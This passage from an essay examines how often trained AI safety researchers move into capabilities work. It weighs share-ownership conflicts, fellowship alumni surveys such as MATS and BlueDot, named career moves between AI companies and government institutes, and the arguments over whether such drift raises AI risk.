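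He was also unsure what general rule to promote. A company could remove the conflict without a pay cut by paying its safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as other employees' pay. If safety staff instead gave up their shares without compensation, safety jobs would pay far less than capabilities jobs at the same company. People who care about both safety and money would then have a new reason to choose capabilities work, so a measure meant to keep safety staff independent could increase drift.

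Neither side of this debate had measurements. The employee's account is weak evidence because the employee might not have noticed the bias. More than 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter warning about losing control of AI, which is slight evidence against the idea that owning shares keeps people quiet, since signers with shares could lose money if governments slowed the industry down. But signing a letter with many colleagues is easier than trying to stop a release. Comparing employees' shareholdings with their recommendations on particular models would give better evidence, but only the companies could do that.

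The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Applicants don't own the shares yet, so they give up nothing by answering calmly.

### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. These barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. According to 80,000 Hours, former employees who spoke out risked losing their shares. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. Carlsmith writes that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which he thinks was bad, but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

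Such an agreement could keep an employee from leaving for a job that requires her to speak freely about AI companies, such as one in policy or independent testing, but only if she knows the terms before she decides to resign. The agreements are more likely to cause drift by misleading people outside. A fellow considering an offer can hear from contented employees, but former employees who signed an agreement can't tell her that they left because the company neglected safety.

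OpenAI's decision to end the practice is good evidence that the agreements existed, but it doesn't show how many people they kept at the company or silenced. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, so the terms didn't keep everyone there. If former employees criticised the company no more often after the terms ended than before, the agreements probably had little effect on what outsiders knew. Even without formal agreements, former employees may avoid criticising the company because they still own shares or want a reference.

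### Precautions that individuals take

Some employees pledge to give shares away. Anthropic's staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company donates three times as much on top. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one to one. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares could keep $5 million and send charities $20 million, while a later recruit with the same amount could keep $7.5 million and send them $5 million. One Anthropic employee told Carlsmith's readers that they had made a legally binding pledge to give away half, the most the company will match. The company's seven co-founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL.

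An employee who pledges shares to charity stands to gain less for herself, but she may still want the share price to rise so that her charities get more. A generous company match could give her a new reason to stay, because if she leaves, her charities lose both her unvested shares and the company's contribution. Some of the donated money could fund the safety jobs that the field lacks, but how much it would help is hard to predict because charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for donations.

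Refusing the shares removes the conflict more completely, but it means giving up a lot of money. The employee who defended holding shares had seriously considered refusing them or committing all of them to donations, mainly to show independence. Carlsmith plans to keep the question open and may give his up later. Giving them up is likely to become harder if their value rises.

80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to keep friends elsewhere and stay in contact with others who work on AI risk. It warns against talking only to people who profit from the company's success. Carlsmith intends to live so that he would be financially comfortable if he quit or if Anthropic's shares lost their value.

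He also said in advance what would make him leave. If he couldn't do about as much public writing as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to go. If he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to admit it and resign. Because he published these intentions, other people can remind him of them. But he will judge for himself whether the conditions have been met, and his judgement could shift if his views change. A stricter promise would name an event that other people could check, such as the company releasing a model after its own tests had found a particular danger, and let a friend outside the company decide whether it had happened.

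## How many trained safety researchers end up in capabilities work

The few public counts of where trained safety researchers go to work come from the programmes that train them and from one person who looked up the programmes' graduates. In the counts that include capabilities work, between about 1% and 11% of alumni do it.

### Surveys of MATS alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 46% of them replied, or 72 people, so about 85 did not. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (ways of using a model safely even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 56 people, or 78%. One person, or 1.4%, was working or interning on AI capabilities, and the other 15 were in neither group.

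These categories depend on what alumni said about themselves. The jobs they described included work on a pre-training team, which is capabilities work by almost any definition. An engineer on a human-feedback team is harder to classify, and could honestly have called her work alignment.

The 21 independent researchers were doing safety work when they answered. But grants for such work run out, so many probably had to find an employer soon afterwards. Excluding all 21 lowers the ratio of safety to capabilities workers from 56:1 to 35:1.

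MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, a response rate of about 28% if it asked all 446 of the fellows it claimed that winter. Its analysis has no category for capabilities work. A table covering 106 of the respondents puts about 95% of them at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier companies, so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. That could be true if most of them worked on company safety teams, but the summary below the table gives a much lower range for safety organisations, "50–80%+", so the employer figures are too unreliable to use. Alumni most often said they had gained better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30), both of which are as useful in applying for a capabilities job as for a safety job.

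In a recruitment post for its summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". In another post for the same programme, MATS applied the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. The second version is more informative because everyone it covers had been out of the programme for about a year or more. MATS doesn't explain in either post how it got the figure or what the other 20% were doing.

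In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that MATS's "longitudinal" career data, which follow people over time, showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. The commenter presumably works for MATS, since they called them "our alumni".

The 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities work leaves out alumni who do neither. At that ratio, at most 11% of alumni are in capabilities work, and only if everyone does one or the other. If 80% are in safety work, as the recruitment posts claim, then 10% are in capabilities work and 10% are doing something else. Among 446 fellows, 10% would be about 45 people, slightly more than the 40 technical safety staff listed at Anthropic in the 2025 count of the field.

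The commenter didn't say how many alumni were in the data, what date it was from, or how it classified people on company safety teams, and no one can check the ratio from MATS's published figures. The ratio still deserves some weight, because someone defending MATS has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many alumni went into capabilities work.

### Public profiles

Christopher Clay analysed the profiles of 647 people for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, so he didn't need them to answer a survey. They came from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of them, GovAI, a research institute that works on AI governance, for 118, and ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, for 84. The rest came from six smaller programmes.

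During a summer research project, probably in 2025, Clay estimated that around 80% of the people he profiled were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader was surprised that the share was so high, he replied that he had been "eyeballing it" without a formal definition, and that MATS had found a similar proportion. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because a third of his profiles are of MATS fellows. Clay describes his results as directional.

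Another reader thought the biggest unanswered question was how many alumni worked for the companies "creating the risks", and in which roles. Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked for these companies, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. The 30 may include people in policy, security or operations, and some who do safety work under a general job title, so the estimate is probably too high for capabilities work at frontier companies. But it leaves out capabilities jobs elsewhere, such as at a startup that trains coding agents, so it could be too low for capabilities work as a whole.

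About a third of the people in the dataset went through GovAI or three other programmes that mainly prepare people for policy work or journalism. Few of them could have got a job on a training team. If all 30 or so people who went into capabilities work had come from the remaining programmes, they would have made up about 7% of those programmes' fellows.

Clay also included people who were still on a fellowship, and 11% of the whole group had gone on to another one (20% at ERA and 7% at MATS). People on a second fellowship are doing safety work but haven't yet had to choose between a safety job and a company job, so counting them as having stayed in the field may overstate how many will stay.

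BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that runs introductory courses, also tracked the careers of people at an earlier stage. In 2022 it accepted 342 of 450 applicants to an online alignment course. From their CVs and application forms, it estimated that 18 of those accepted (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed them and searched for their LinkedIn profiles, websites and other writing, and concluded that 123 (36%) were now working on safety more or less full time.

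BlueDot treated 105 of the 123 as newcomers. Twenty had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them enter the field sooner or do better work.

The main strength of this count is that BlueDot looked up everyone it had accepted, including people who ignored the survey, and counted anyone with no visible safety work as outside the field. Its attendance records from 2022 were poor, so the 342 probably include some people who dropped out. BlueDot also had an interest in finding that its course worked, and it could have interpreted "signs of AI safety-motivated work" generously when reading LinkedIn profiles.

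BlueDot didn't report what the other 219 people were doing. Some had presumably never planned a safety career, but others may have wanted one and now train commercial models. BlueDot had their original career plans and had already looked up their jobs, so it could have counted how many were diverted in this way.

### Claims without a method

Other programmes publish less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a comparison of their claims, notes that LASR Labs, a research programme in London, states only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni are in AI safety or security. Talos Network, a fellowship for European AI policy, gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme in the comparison that had commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it.

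BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". As the comparison notes, it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. BlueDot also tells prospective students that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community, so a graduate who joined one of those companies to improve its chatbot might count as a success.

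Lists of successful alumni are even less useful for measuring drift. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of more than 200 fellows, chosen because they work on reducing risks from frontier AI. None of the 27 is listed at a frontier company, but anyone who had joined one to work on capabilities would not have been eligible. At least one entry is also out of date, placing an alumna at GovAI although her profile on the same page says she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* includes Google DeepMind among its alumni's destinations that year, but that isn't enough to tell whether anyone joined a safety team there.

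### The counts under one definition

The table treats work on company safety teams as safety work, as most of these counts seem to, and includes capabilities work at any employer.

| Count | People covered | Date | In safety work | In capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey | 72 who replied, of about 157 | 2024 | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS career data, from a forum comment | Not stated | 2026 | At most 89% | At most 11% |
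| Clay's profiles | 647 people from nine fellowships | Probably 2025 | About 80% | Up to about 4.5% at frontier companies, unknown elsewhere |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | All 342 people accepted | 2024 | 36% | Not reported |

BlueDot's 36% is lower than the figures near 80% mostly because the programmes admit different people. Fellows have usually done some research already and given up several months to do more, while people on an introductory course may just be curious. BlueDot's figure is therefore poor evidence that people trained in safety drift into capabilities work. Most people who take a first course in a subject don't make a career of it, and most of the 219 may never have had a realistic chance of a safety job or a capabilities job.

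The 1.4% figure and the 8 to 1 ratio are harder to reconcile, since both concern MATS alumni. The most likely explanations are that people who had left safety work didn't answer the 2024 survey, that more alumni left after it, or that MATS uses a broader definition of capabilities work in its career data.

### The 85 who didn't answer

One capabilities worker among 72 respondents is a very small number to generalise from. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the 157 alumni, finding only one would be statistically compatible with up to about nine capabilities workers among all 157, or 6%.

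The respondents were not a random sample, because alumni chose whether to answer. Based on the survey alone, the true share in capabilities work could be anywhere from about 0.6% (1 in 157), if none of the 85 alumni who didn't answer were doing it, to about 55% (86 in 157), if all of them were.

| Share of the 85 silent alumni in capabilities work | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
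| 1.4%, the same as among respondents | 1.4% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| All | 55% |

The top of this range isn't plausible, because many MATS alumni work publicly at safety nonprofits, and some of them will have been too busy to answer the survey. But if even one in ten of the alumni who didn't respond did capabilities work, the published figure was too low by a factor of more than four.

The 8 to 1 ratio gives a rough idea of how different the 85 alumni who didn't answer might have been. With 80% in safety work, it would imply about 16 capabilities workers among all 157 alumni. If it already held in 2024, 15 of them were among those 85, or 18% of the group. Only one in 16 capabilities workers would then have answered the survey, compared with half of all other alumni.

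Such a large difference is possible, though it would be surprising. An alumna who has moved to a pre-training team may feel little connection to MATS, or may not want to tell the people who trained her for safety work. MATS raises money partly on its alumni's careers, and someone who likes the programme may not want to make its results look worse. It seems more likely that all three explanations play some part. MATS advises its staff not to read the results of its 2025 survey as unbiased, and to use them only as an upper bound on how well the programme does.

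MATS could narrow this range without a new survey. It knows the names of the 85 alumni who didn't answer, and most of them probably have a public profile. Looking up even 30 of them at random would show whether the group resembles the alumni who did answer.

### What profiles and snapshots miss

Public profiles can also be unreliable. People write them for future employers, and a profile may not show a reassignment, so Clay could have counted someone as working on safety after she had moved to a training team. Clay could also have missed safety researchers whose profiles name only the company.

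Clay's data leave out people whose profiles he couldn't find. They include 218 MATS fellows, fewer than half of the 446 the programme claimed, though some of the 446 may have finished after he collected his data. It isn't clear which way these omissions bias the result. Active safety researchers want readers and collaborators, so they have reasons to be easy to find, but engineers at well-known companies also tend to maintain their profiles.

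A snapshot also includes many people who have had little time to leave. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had doubled in size every year, so at any moment about half its alumni are recent. Suppose a programme trains 50 people in its first year, 100 in its second and 200 in its third, and that each year 5% of those still in safety work leave for capabilities jobs. One year after the last group finishes, about 27 of the 350 have left. The programme could truthfully report 8%, even though 40% of any group would leave within ten years at the same rate.

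Measuring that rate requires following the same people for several years. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years as an open question that his dataset could help answer. The commenter who gave the 8 to 1 ratio implies that MATS already has such data. BlueDot checked its 2022 group after about two years, but a single check can't show whether people left soon after the course or are still leaving.

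### Applicants who never got in

The counts cover only people whom a programme accepted. MATS turned away roughly 2,090 of its 2,210 applicants for summer 2026, and no published count shows where they went. Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with safety research experience. He thinks the best way for many of them to build their skills may be a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company.

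Rejected applicants so outnumber fellows that more of them could end up in capabilities work even if they move into it at a lower rate. If one in twenty of the roughly 2,100 rejected applicants took a capabilities job, that would be about 105 people. If one in ten of the 120 accepted fellows did, it would be 12. Some of the 105 would have done capabilities work anyway, and some will get into another programme next year. But many of the others would count as diversions, and a fellowship's alumni records can't include them.

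People who thought about safety work and never applied are harder still to count, because no programme has any record of them.

Rejected applicants would also make a useful comparison group. Kidd has discussed what could be learned if MATS selected applicants at random and compared the outcomes of those accepted and rejected after 6 to 18 months. Unlike a count of alumni, such a trial could show whether the fellowship makes people more or less likely to end up in capabilities work. But six months would be too short to detect many people leaving safety work, since most fellows would still be on an extension or in a first job.

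### Diversion, exit and pay

None of the counts distinguishes people who went straight into capabilities work from people who left a safety job for it. The single capabilities worker in the 2024 survey may have gone straight from MATS to a company, or may have spent a year at a nonprofit first. The difference matters for reducing the number of MATS alumni who move into capabilities work. More junior safety posts would help if most of the 45 or so people implied by the 8 to 1 ratio never found a safety job, but if most of them had one and left, their former employers need to find out why.

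Because junior posts are scarce, diversion is the better guess for recent fellows. BlueDot's figures are very weak evidence about exits. BlueDot counted all 105 additional safety workers as newcomers, which implies that the 18 people already in the field in 2022 were still there two years later. But it may have subtracted 18 from 123 without checking whether anyone had left. Even if nobody left, a group of 18 is too small to rule out an exit rate of 15% over two years.

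The evidence on pay is weaker still, because none of the published results include what alumni earn, which offers they turned down or why they took their jobs. If 10% of fellows go into capabilities work, the other 90% may have turned down much higher pay, or few of them may ever have had a company offer. Under the pay model described earlier, these two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about how much people will give up to do safety work.

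Pay could also be moving many researchers from nonprofits to company safety teams, though they are counted here as having stayed in safety. Such moves may be getting more common, since Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling. If companies mostly use their money to hire safety researchers for safety work, the pay gap could shift much of the field from nonprofits to companies while the share in capabilities work stays close to zero.

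## Moves between companies, nonprofits and government institutes

Individual careers reveal moves that alumni surveys miss, such as those from nonprofits to company safety teams. Named cases show where people move but not how often, because nobody lists the colleagues who stayed. The public cases are also unusual, since newspapers report when a safety lead resigns with a warning but rarely when an engineer leaves a nonprofit for a pre-training team.

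### From nonprofits to companies

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, started a company called Mechanize with two former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. In their founding statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn real jobs by trial and error. They wanted to automate all work as soon as possible, and estimated the potential market from current wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

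Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. She assumes that he had been doing safety work. Fortune describes Epoch as an industry watchdog, but Epoch's stated purpose is to study what drives AI and forecast its effects on the economy and society. Someone could do that without any particular wish to reduce harm. Mechanize's work is easier to classify because its whole purpose is to make AI systems more capable.

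Mechanize's founders needed few new skills. A nonprofit that measures what models can do has to invent realistic tasks and a way to score them, and a company can train models on the same kind of task. Mechanize resembles the startups that Habryka expected young founders to build, except that its founders had years of experience studying AI.

Founders' shares can become worth far more than a nonprofit salary, so money may have played a part. But Barnett and colleagues said they wanted faster growth and higher living standards, and people who believe automation will bring these might well have started the company without expecting to get rich. The case is better evidence of a disagreement about whether automation is good than of the effect of pay.

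Other moves from nonprofits to companies are harder to call drift. Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic too. If company safety jobs count as drift, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of safety nonprofits, has lost senior people to it.

### Into and out of government

Government institutes pay less than the better-paid nonprofits. ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a copy of an advert from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives £65,000 to £145,000 as the range for most offers. At $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly $85,000 to $190,000, so the top of the range is almost $100,000 below METR's lowest advertised salary. A researcher in London would compare the offer with other London jobs, though, and these may pay less than jobs in San Francisco, so the pay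 gap she faces is probably smaller.

The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but the technical allowance that makes up part of each salary doesn't count towards this contribution. Someone with a base of £70,000 and an allowance of £35,000 would have about £20,000 a year paid into her pension, which is generous but doesn't help her pay a mortgage now. The government has already exempted the job from the civil service's usual pay framework for technology staff.

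The AI Security Institute also emphasises its influence to attract applicants. In its advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026, it mentions direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with frontier companies, and describes itself as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

Some people have accepted that bargain, including Irving, who came to the institute from Google DeepMind. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) describes a staff from around the world with direct experience of the frontiers of AI. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, had joined only a few months earlier. His end-of-year message is partly an advertisement, and he doesn't say how many recruits came from companies or how many have gone back.

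People also leave government work for nonprofits. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the career of Wallich, a trainer who developed a course with a colleague at the institute. More than 400 civil servants have taken it. He now works at the nonprofit Constellation, where he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship and still trains people for safety work. Wallich thinks safety staffing at public institutions grows more slowly than private AI development.

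These sources don't show the turnover rate at the British institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because a job advert may be for a new post or to replace someone who left. There is some reason to expect staff to leave for companies, because people who test models for a government learn skills that companies want, and the pay model predicts that a large pay gap will attract some of them. Measuring these moves would require knowing how many staff there were at the start of a year and where everyone who left that year went.

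### From one company's safety team to another's

At the end of 2020, a group led by Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Whether OpenAI's safety staff left with him depends on who counts as safety staff. The main group working on alignment at the time had seven members, and according to a later tally, four of them were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. But Anthropic's founders and early recruits included four people from outside that group: Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research; Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy; Chris Olah, the head of its interpretability team; and Jack Clark, its policy director.

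OpenAI then hired other people who cared about alignment, including Jan Leike to lead the alignment team, and Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked together on forecasting and policy. All three have since left.

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, found Leike's new role almost identical to his old one. He would study how people can supervise models whose work they can't easily check, how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, and how to use AI to do alignment research. Judged by these tasks, Leike stayed in safety research, so the field did not lose a researcher. He may have gained better support, since OpenAI never gave his old team the resources it had promised.

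John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had promoted WebGPT as alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* (Sodium, 2024) reproduces his note to colleagues, in which he said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. If his earlier work counts as capabilities work, this was a move into safety.

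*An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* reports a third case, that of Andrea Vallone, who joined Anthropic's alignment team under Leike. At OpenAI she had worked on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and had helped develop rule-based rewards, a training method that gives a model a higher score when its answers follow written rules. Anthropic has also recruited from Google DeepMind, including the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who announced his move in a 2025 post listed in *‘Anthropic’ directory*, a reading list.

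Lazzaro inferred from Leike's case that a company's commitment to safety may become an important factor in recruitment. The later moves fit that idea, but a simpler explanation could also be that researchers follow colleagues they respect. Once Leike was at Anthropic, for example, Vallone could join a team led by someone from her old employer. Both companies pay very well, so pay explains these moves less well than it explains a move out of a nonprofit, and the moves are poor evidence of how much anyone would give up to work on safety.

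SignalFire, an investment firm that follows technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. That figure covers engineers in general, so it would include many people who have never worked on safety. It also doesn't show how many people moved.

### Resignations with a warning

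Two safety researchers left their companies in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and argued in the *New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated. That same week, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, the second safety team it had dissolved in under two years. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) treats the three events as one pattern.

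The two people resigned over different concerns. Hitzig objected to a particular product decision, and someone who thinks AI safety means preventing catastrophes might not call hers a safety resignation. Neither resignation was drift by itself, since neither person left safety work for a capabilities job. Someone who resigns and then campaigns for limits on AI may still be doing safety work, even though she has left a safety team.

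One list of people who left OpenAI around the spring of 2024 has eight names, including Leike, Kokotajlo and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team with Leike. Leike joined a rival, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which has since taken investment from Alphabet and Nvidia. Safe Superintelligence is another disputed case because it presents developing extremely capable AI as a safety project.

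How large a loss eight departures are depends on the size of the safety staff. Mentat's paper *Safety's rounding error* reports Glass.ai's count of about 200 at OpenAI, whereas the 2025 analysis of the field estimated 15. Eight people are 4% of 200 and 53% of 15. Both estimates date from after the departures and use different definitions, but the gap between them shows why a list of names can't be turned into a departure rate.

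The reasons people give are also easy to oversimplify. A former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies were not. A journalist could reasonably describe that as a safety resignation, which would mislead readers about the policies. People who leave for a better salary seldom publish an explanation, so the press hears much more from those who leave in protest.

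### Changing work without changing employer

In August 2026 Anthropic said about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. This is the largest reported reassignment to work resembling safety. If all 150 counted as safety staff, they would more than double the 119 that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March.

Some of these engineers probably shouldn't count as working on AI safety. Preventing the theft of a model reduces the risk that criminals or hostile governments will misuse it, and 80,000 Hours recommends jobs in this area. Privacy is a safety concern under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition but not under narrower ones. Reliability work may mostly keep the service running for paying customers. The engineers could also return to product work after a few months, and their job titles might never change.

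Companies have good reason to announce moves into safety work and none to announce moves from safety to capabilities work, so evidence of the latter comes mostly from people's later accounts. The most prominent case is Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's AI safety team before he became vice president of research and directed much of its capabilities work. One outsider recalls that Sam McCandlish did a fellowship on OpenAI's safety team before he built the group that studied scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Both men later co-founded Anthropic.

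Amodei's case suggests that people can drift from safety work without losing their concern about risk. Judged by his tasks, he drifted when he was promoted, yet he later left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. He now runs a frontier AI company that employs a large share of the field's researchers.

When a company closes a safety team, it may also reassign the members. After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams, the remaining members could have continued the same work under other managers or moved to product teams. Outsiders rarely learn what the members worked on afterward, so they usually can't tell which happened.

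### Does Anthropic employ half the talent?

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People have moved to Anthropic from several places, which has led to strong claims about its share of the field. In a 2026 online argument about the company and the movement, one participant wrote that more than half of effective altruism's "talent-weighted" safety people worked there, meaning that more able researchers counted for more.

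When someone asked for the basis of the claim, its author said they had made spreadsheets over the years and checked the number with other people. Their current guess was about 55%. Listing organisations and their full-time safety staff gave a figure well above 50%, but the author thought this overcounted. They didn't publish the spreadsheets in the exchange or explain how they had measured talent. The questioner was sceptical, especially if the claim included people in non-technical work.

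The 55% figure for Anthropic's share of safety talent looks high compared with public headcounts. The 2025 analysis lists 604 technical safety workers, of whom 40 (7%) are at Anthropic. Using Glass.ai's higher count of 119 for Anthropic raises its share to 17%. With that count, Anthropic would have 55% of the talent only if its average safety employee counted for almost six times as much as the average one elsewhere.

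This calculation can't refute the claim, though, because it includes university researchers and others with no connection to effective altruism, whom the claim leaves out. Anthropic also said that 119 was much too low. If it had 400 safety staff, each would need to count for only 1.7 times as much as someone elsewhere for the claim to hold. That isn't absurd for a company that can choose from most of the field, but the result depends so heavily on the weights that the 55% is best treated as one informed person's impression.

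The person who made the claim argued that a movement with half its talent at one company can't easily be independent of that company, because employees tend to defer to their employer. The sceptic answered that people can work and socialise together while holding very different views, and thought that Anthropic's leaders disagreed with most safety people in the movement. In the same dispute, a MIRI employee described much of the movement's work on catastrophic AI risk as in practice a "talent pipeline" for Anthropic.

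### Measuring moves from online profiles

Researchers could use online career profiles, rather than impressions, to estimate some of the rates at which people move between companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Data companies collect profiles that list each person's employers, job titles and dates. Researchers put each person's jobs in order, label every job by type, and record a move whenever two consecutive jobs have different employers. They then count the moves from each employer to every other.

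Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained a term from their list of AI keywords, and classified each move by the job the person was leaving. They treated subsidiaries as part of their parent company and kept only moves between firms with headquarters in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

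Li and colleagues found that AI workers increasingly went to a small group of firms. The 10% of firms that took in the most received 73% of the moves in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. They estimate that an American firm that had taken in twice as many AI workers as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other kinds of worker. The gap is small, and they note that it may only reflect lasting differences in how attractive firms are. It doesn't prove that recruits attract more recruits, as Leike may have attracted Vallone.

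In the United States, about 73% of the firms at the centre of the AI network in one year were still there the next, compared with 91% in the network for other work. New companies therefore had a better chance of becoming major employers of AI workers than of other workers.

The study can't show drift because its labels separate AI work from other work, but not safety work from capabilities work. Leike's move to Anthropic would have counted as an ordinary move between two American AI firms. The data also end in 2022, before the AI Security Institute and Mechanize existed and before most of the moves described here. They omit reassignments and transfers between Google and Google DeepMind because the employer stays the same. They would also omit someone who left the British institute for OpenAI, even if the database covered government bodies, because the move is from Europe to the United States.

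Researchers could adapt the method to count safety staff. They could label nearly all the research jobs at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research as safety work, and search profiles at frontier companies for terms such as "interpretability" or "red-teaming". They would have to exclude factory inspectors with "safety" in their titles and managers responsible for "strategic alignment". Many AI researchers have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't describe their work, so identifying those who work on safety would require papers or team pages. Adding the lists of former fellows would let researchers separate diversions from exits.

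Labelling errors distort estimates of job moves more than they distort headcounts. Suppose that 1,000 people do safety work and 50 of them leave for capabilities jobs in a year. If researchers detect all 50 exits but wrongly label 5% of the 950 who stayed as having left, they will add about 48 false exits and report an exit rate of nearly 10% instead of 5%. They could remove most of the false exits by checking all 98 apparent leavers individually, which is feasible in a field this small. People who switched from safety to capabilities work under the same job title would be harder to find, because their profiles would look the same.

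## Does the drift make AI riskier?

Even an exact count of the people who leave safety work would not show how much harm their leaving does. The argument that drift makes AI more dangerous has five premises:

1. Safety work is short of capable people.
2. The people who drift would have done useful safety work.
3. In their new jobs they speed up capabilities progress.
4. Faster capabilities progress raises the risk from AI.
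5. Nobody equally good would have done the same capabilities work anyway.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what safety work loses, and the other three are about what capabilities work gains. Either harm can happen without the other. When a METR researcher leaves to teach physics, safety work loses a researcher but AI progress doesn't speed up. A programmer who leaves a bank for a pre-training team speeds up AI without taking anything from safety work. So someone who isn't worried about the speed of AI progress can still think the drift is harmful, as long as safety work loses something.

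### What safety work loses

The large number of applicants is the main reason to doubt that safety work is short of people. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished the application), according to Kidd's replies to comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd has also written that many of the proficient applicants MATS rejects can't find a better option. If a beginner takes a company job, a safety employer can usually hire someone nearly as good, so the field loses only the difference between what the two would contribute.

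The usual reply is that the field is short of people who can supervise others or work alone, as employers told Teichman. When one of them leaves, junior posts may disappear too. But there may be more potential supervisors than employers think. Applications to mentor at MATS have been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. Some of those it rejected were probably too junior, or worked on topics it didn't want. Even so, the first premise looks true for experienced researchers and mostly false for beginners.

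Critics of the second premise doubt that the lost work would have achieved much. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thinks most current alignment work is useless, though no more so than most work in any field. The commenter expects one more technical researcher to make little difference, and thinks people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the risk. Habryka asked Kidd whether progress on safety would be different if the people doing applied safety work at the big organisations had never worked there. Habryka considered Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about as well aligned as Anthropic's models.

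Kidd answered that he doesn't think Anthropic's safety work has zero value, and that he would like more people to do it at both companies. Neither of them had a measurement of its value. The comparison with Kimi K2 is weak evidence, because Moonshot could use alignment methods that safety researchers elsewhere had already published. If most safety projects fail but a few matter a great deal, losing a researcher still does harm on average, because nobody knows in advance whose project will succeed.

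AI may also reduce what beginners can contribute. A commenter on the same essay, who expects AI to outperform top human experts around 2028, guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Someone replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, and the commenter agreed that the problem is much smaller in policy and communication. If the forecast is right, beginners who drift would have added little to safety work and will add little to capabilities work. Experienced researchers would matter more, because they could do useful work before 2028.

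### What capabilities work gains

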